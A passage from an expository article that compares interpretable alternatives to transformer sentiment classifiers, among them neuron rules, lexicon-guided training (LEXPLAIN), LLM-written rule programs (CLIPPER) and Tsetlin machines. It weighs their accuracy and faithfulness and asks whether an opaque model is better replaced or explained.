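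The keywords seem to lose much of DistilBERT's accuracy. For sadness, they had an F1 of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex, an existing emotion lexicon compiled from people's judgements. An F1 for one emotion isn't directly comparable with accuracy over four, but 0.499 is poor for a DistilBERT substitute.

The positions also added little by the last layer. "Sad" appears there at the start, at the end, after the subject and after the verb, so the rule is nearly equivalent to checking whether the tweet contains "sad". The researchers similarly conclude that the deeper layers respond mainly to whether an important word is present. A reader therefore has to check the neurons, the masking and the position labels, and ends up with something close to an ordinary word list.

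### Training a model to explain itself

*LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) uses a lexicon to train the transformer itself. It builds on SelfExplain, a classifier based on the language model XLNet that ranks the phrases of a text by relevance. To estimate a phrase's relevance, SelfExplain subtracts the phrase's vector from the vector of the whole text and computes how much the probability of the correct label falls.

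LEXPLAIN adds a penalty during training. Whenever a phrase contains a lexicon word, the model should become undecided once that phrase is subtracted, giving every class the same probability. The training objective becomes:

loss = classification loss + α₁ · phrase loss + α₂ · distance from undecided

The phrase loss comes from SelfExplain, and α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each addition. Accuracy on SST-2 was 93.9%, compared with 93.4% for SelfExplain.

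To measure sufficiency, Ahia and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier to predict the model's answer from its top-ranked phrases alone. The other two datasets contain tweets labelled for toxicity.

| Dataset | SelfExplain, top phrase | LEXPLAIN, top phrase | SelfExplain, top two | LEXPLAIN, top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 65.0% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| FDCL18 (toxicity) | 82.3% | 83.8% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
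| DWMW17 (toxicity) | 88.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% | 91.1% |

The phrases became slightly more informative in five of the six comparisons. On SST-2, however, the top phrase still reveals the model's answer only 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Three annotators also compared the two models' explanations for 50 SST-2 sentences. The majority preferred LEXPLAIN's explanation for 28% of the sentences (14) and SelfExplain's for 10% (5). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The majority found both explanations satisfactory for 36% of the sentences and neither for 26%. The preference for LEXPLAIN was stronger on the toxicity data, at 24% against 6% and 34% against 8%.

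These preferences measure only plausibility. Training a model to highlight words from a sentiment lexicon should make its explanations more plausible, but it doesn't always work. The model classified a review of a "lackluster" sequel to a classic Disney film as negative, for example, but gave "the classic disney adaptation" as its explanation. Ahia and colleagues say they can't guarantee faithfulness. An organisation that adopts the method also ends up with a new model, whose explanations don't apply to the old one.

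### Classifiers that language models help to write

In 2026, several research teams used large language models to build readable classifiers. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *CODING LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, introduce CLIPPER, which repeatedly shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks it to write one rule as a short program. The rule can be a text pattern, such as "not" shortly before "good". CLIPPER then tests the rule on all the training texts and gives it a weight:

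α = ½ · log(p / q)

Here p and q are the total weights of the positive and negative examples that the rule matches. A small constant, left out here, prevents division by zero. If p is 0.18 and q is 0.02, the rule's weight is ½ · log 9, or about 1.1. Examples that the rules so far misclassify get more weight in the next round. To classify a text, the program adds up the weights of the matching rules and a constant, and takes the sign of the sum. This is the same addition used with a lexicon, with rules in place of words, and it doesn't need the language model.

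After training on 750 review sentences, CLIPPER misclassified 19.2% of Amazon sentences, 24.8% of IMDb sentences and 19.6% of Yelp sentences. On each set, its error rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than that of the better of two older methods for learning rules and decision trees. These results can't be compared directly with those of BERT on SST-2, which has 67,349 training examples. On tabular data, CLIPPER typically produced between 5 and 14 rules, and one training run cost about four cents.

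In *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) use rules that require several words to occur together. Each matching rule votes for or against a class. A rule that requires both "losses" and "narrowed" can match even when the words are far apart. To help the classifier with unfamiliar words, they had GPT-4o write artificial examples for reasons such as "positive due to plot", then extracted typical words for each reason. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.2% on SST-2 and from 90.6% to 92.1% on IMDb. They cite earlier work in which BERT reached 94.0% on SST-2 and 93.5% on IMDb.

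The drawback is that the program adds these typical words to the text before classifying it. To the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending," it adds "plot", "twist", "engaging", "storyline" and "writing", then classifies the review as positive using a rule that requires "plot" and "twist". The explanation is exact for the expanded text, but it includes words the reviewer never wrote. Negation also remains a weakness. The program links "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" to tumours evading the immune system, and the researchers present this as a success.

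Other systems use descriptions instead of words. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) reduces each case to ten yes-or-no features written in plain language and fits a logistic regression to them. Readers can check the ten coefficients, but they must also check whether the program answered the ten questions correctly. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, extract readable features from a neural network that detects AI-written text, then train a small classifier on them. The small classifier did better than the neural detectors on unfamiliar kinds of text. This is a reason to try the approach on sentiment, though the small classifier can give different answers from the original detector.

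### Comparing the options

The accuracy figures below come from different test sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Option | What its explanation describes exactly | Accuracy | What a reader inspects | What classifying a text requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-GAM | Its own answers | 86.9% on SST-2 (BERT: 92.4%) | Dozens of overlapping entries per sentence | Looking up and adding |
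| SenteCon+ | The step from categories to answer | 88.0% on SST | 52 category scores | Running MPNet |
| NEUROLOGIC's neuron rules | The rules' own answers | 80.58% on tweets (DistilBERT: 80.59%) | 114 rules about neurons | Running DistilBERT |
| LEXPLAIN | Nothing guaranteed | 93.9% on SST-2 | A few phrases per text | Running XLNet and a parser |
| Gao and colleagues' rules | Its answers on the expanded text | 85.2% on SST-2 (BERT: 94.0%) | Word combinations, including added words | Matching words |
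| CLIPPER | Its own answers | 75% to 81% on review sentences | A set of short programs | Running the rules |

A lexicon with shifter patterns would also explain its own answers exactly and run cheaply, but experts have to write the patterns.

The options that can be explained exactly in terms of words are less accurate than fine-tuned transformers, and the more accurate options leave part of the decision inside a neural network. Aug-GAM has the best evidence on sentiment for a user who needs every answer explained and can accept some more errors. CLIPPER may be better when there are only a few hundred labelled texts or when people must read the whole classifier.

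### Replacing the transformer or explaining it

The case for replacing an opaque model starts from the limits of explanations. A lexicon that matched the transformer on every text could replace it. If the lexicon doesn't match, some of its explanations are wrong, and a reader with only the lexicon can't tell which. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that explanations added afterwards lose information by summarising the model and are often unfaithful to it. Gao and colleagues cite a 2018 article in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to build interpretable language models.

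The argument is strongest when the interpretable model is about as accurate as the opaque one. In sentiment analysis, it is still less accurate. On the PhraseBank, Aug-GAM makes 7.2 errors per hundred sentences and BERT makes 2.0. A bank deciding how to treat individual customers' complaints might accept the extra errors to get reasons it can check and dispute, but a fund that sorts thousands of headlines a day and never has to justify how it sorted them probably wouldn't.

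An organisation that replaces its transformer with a dictionary may still have to explain the transformer's past decisions. Suppose a company's transformer rejected a customer's complaint in March and the company switched to a dictionary in June. A customer who asks about the March decision needs to know what the transformer did, but the company can use the dictionary only to show how the dictionary would classify the complaint. The company also needs to understand the transformer before replacing it, to find out which customers would get different answers and whether past decisions need correcting.

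NEUROLOGIC is the only system in the table designed to describe an existing classifier. Aug-GAM could be adapted to do this by fitting its weights to the transformer's log odds instead of to human labels. It would then be a linear imitator that uses phrases as well as words, so it could reproduce some of the context that a word list misses. Singh and colleagues did not test this version, so the organisation would have to check its fidelity and phrase scores, as with any other extracted lexicon.
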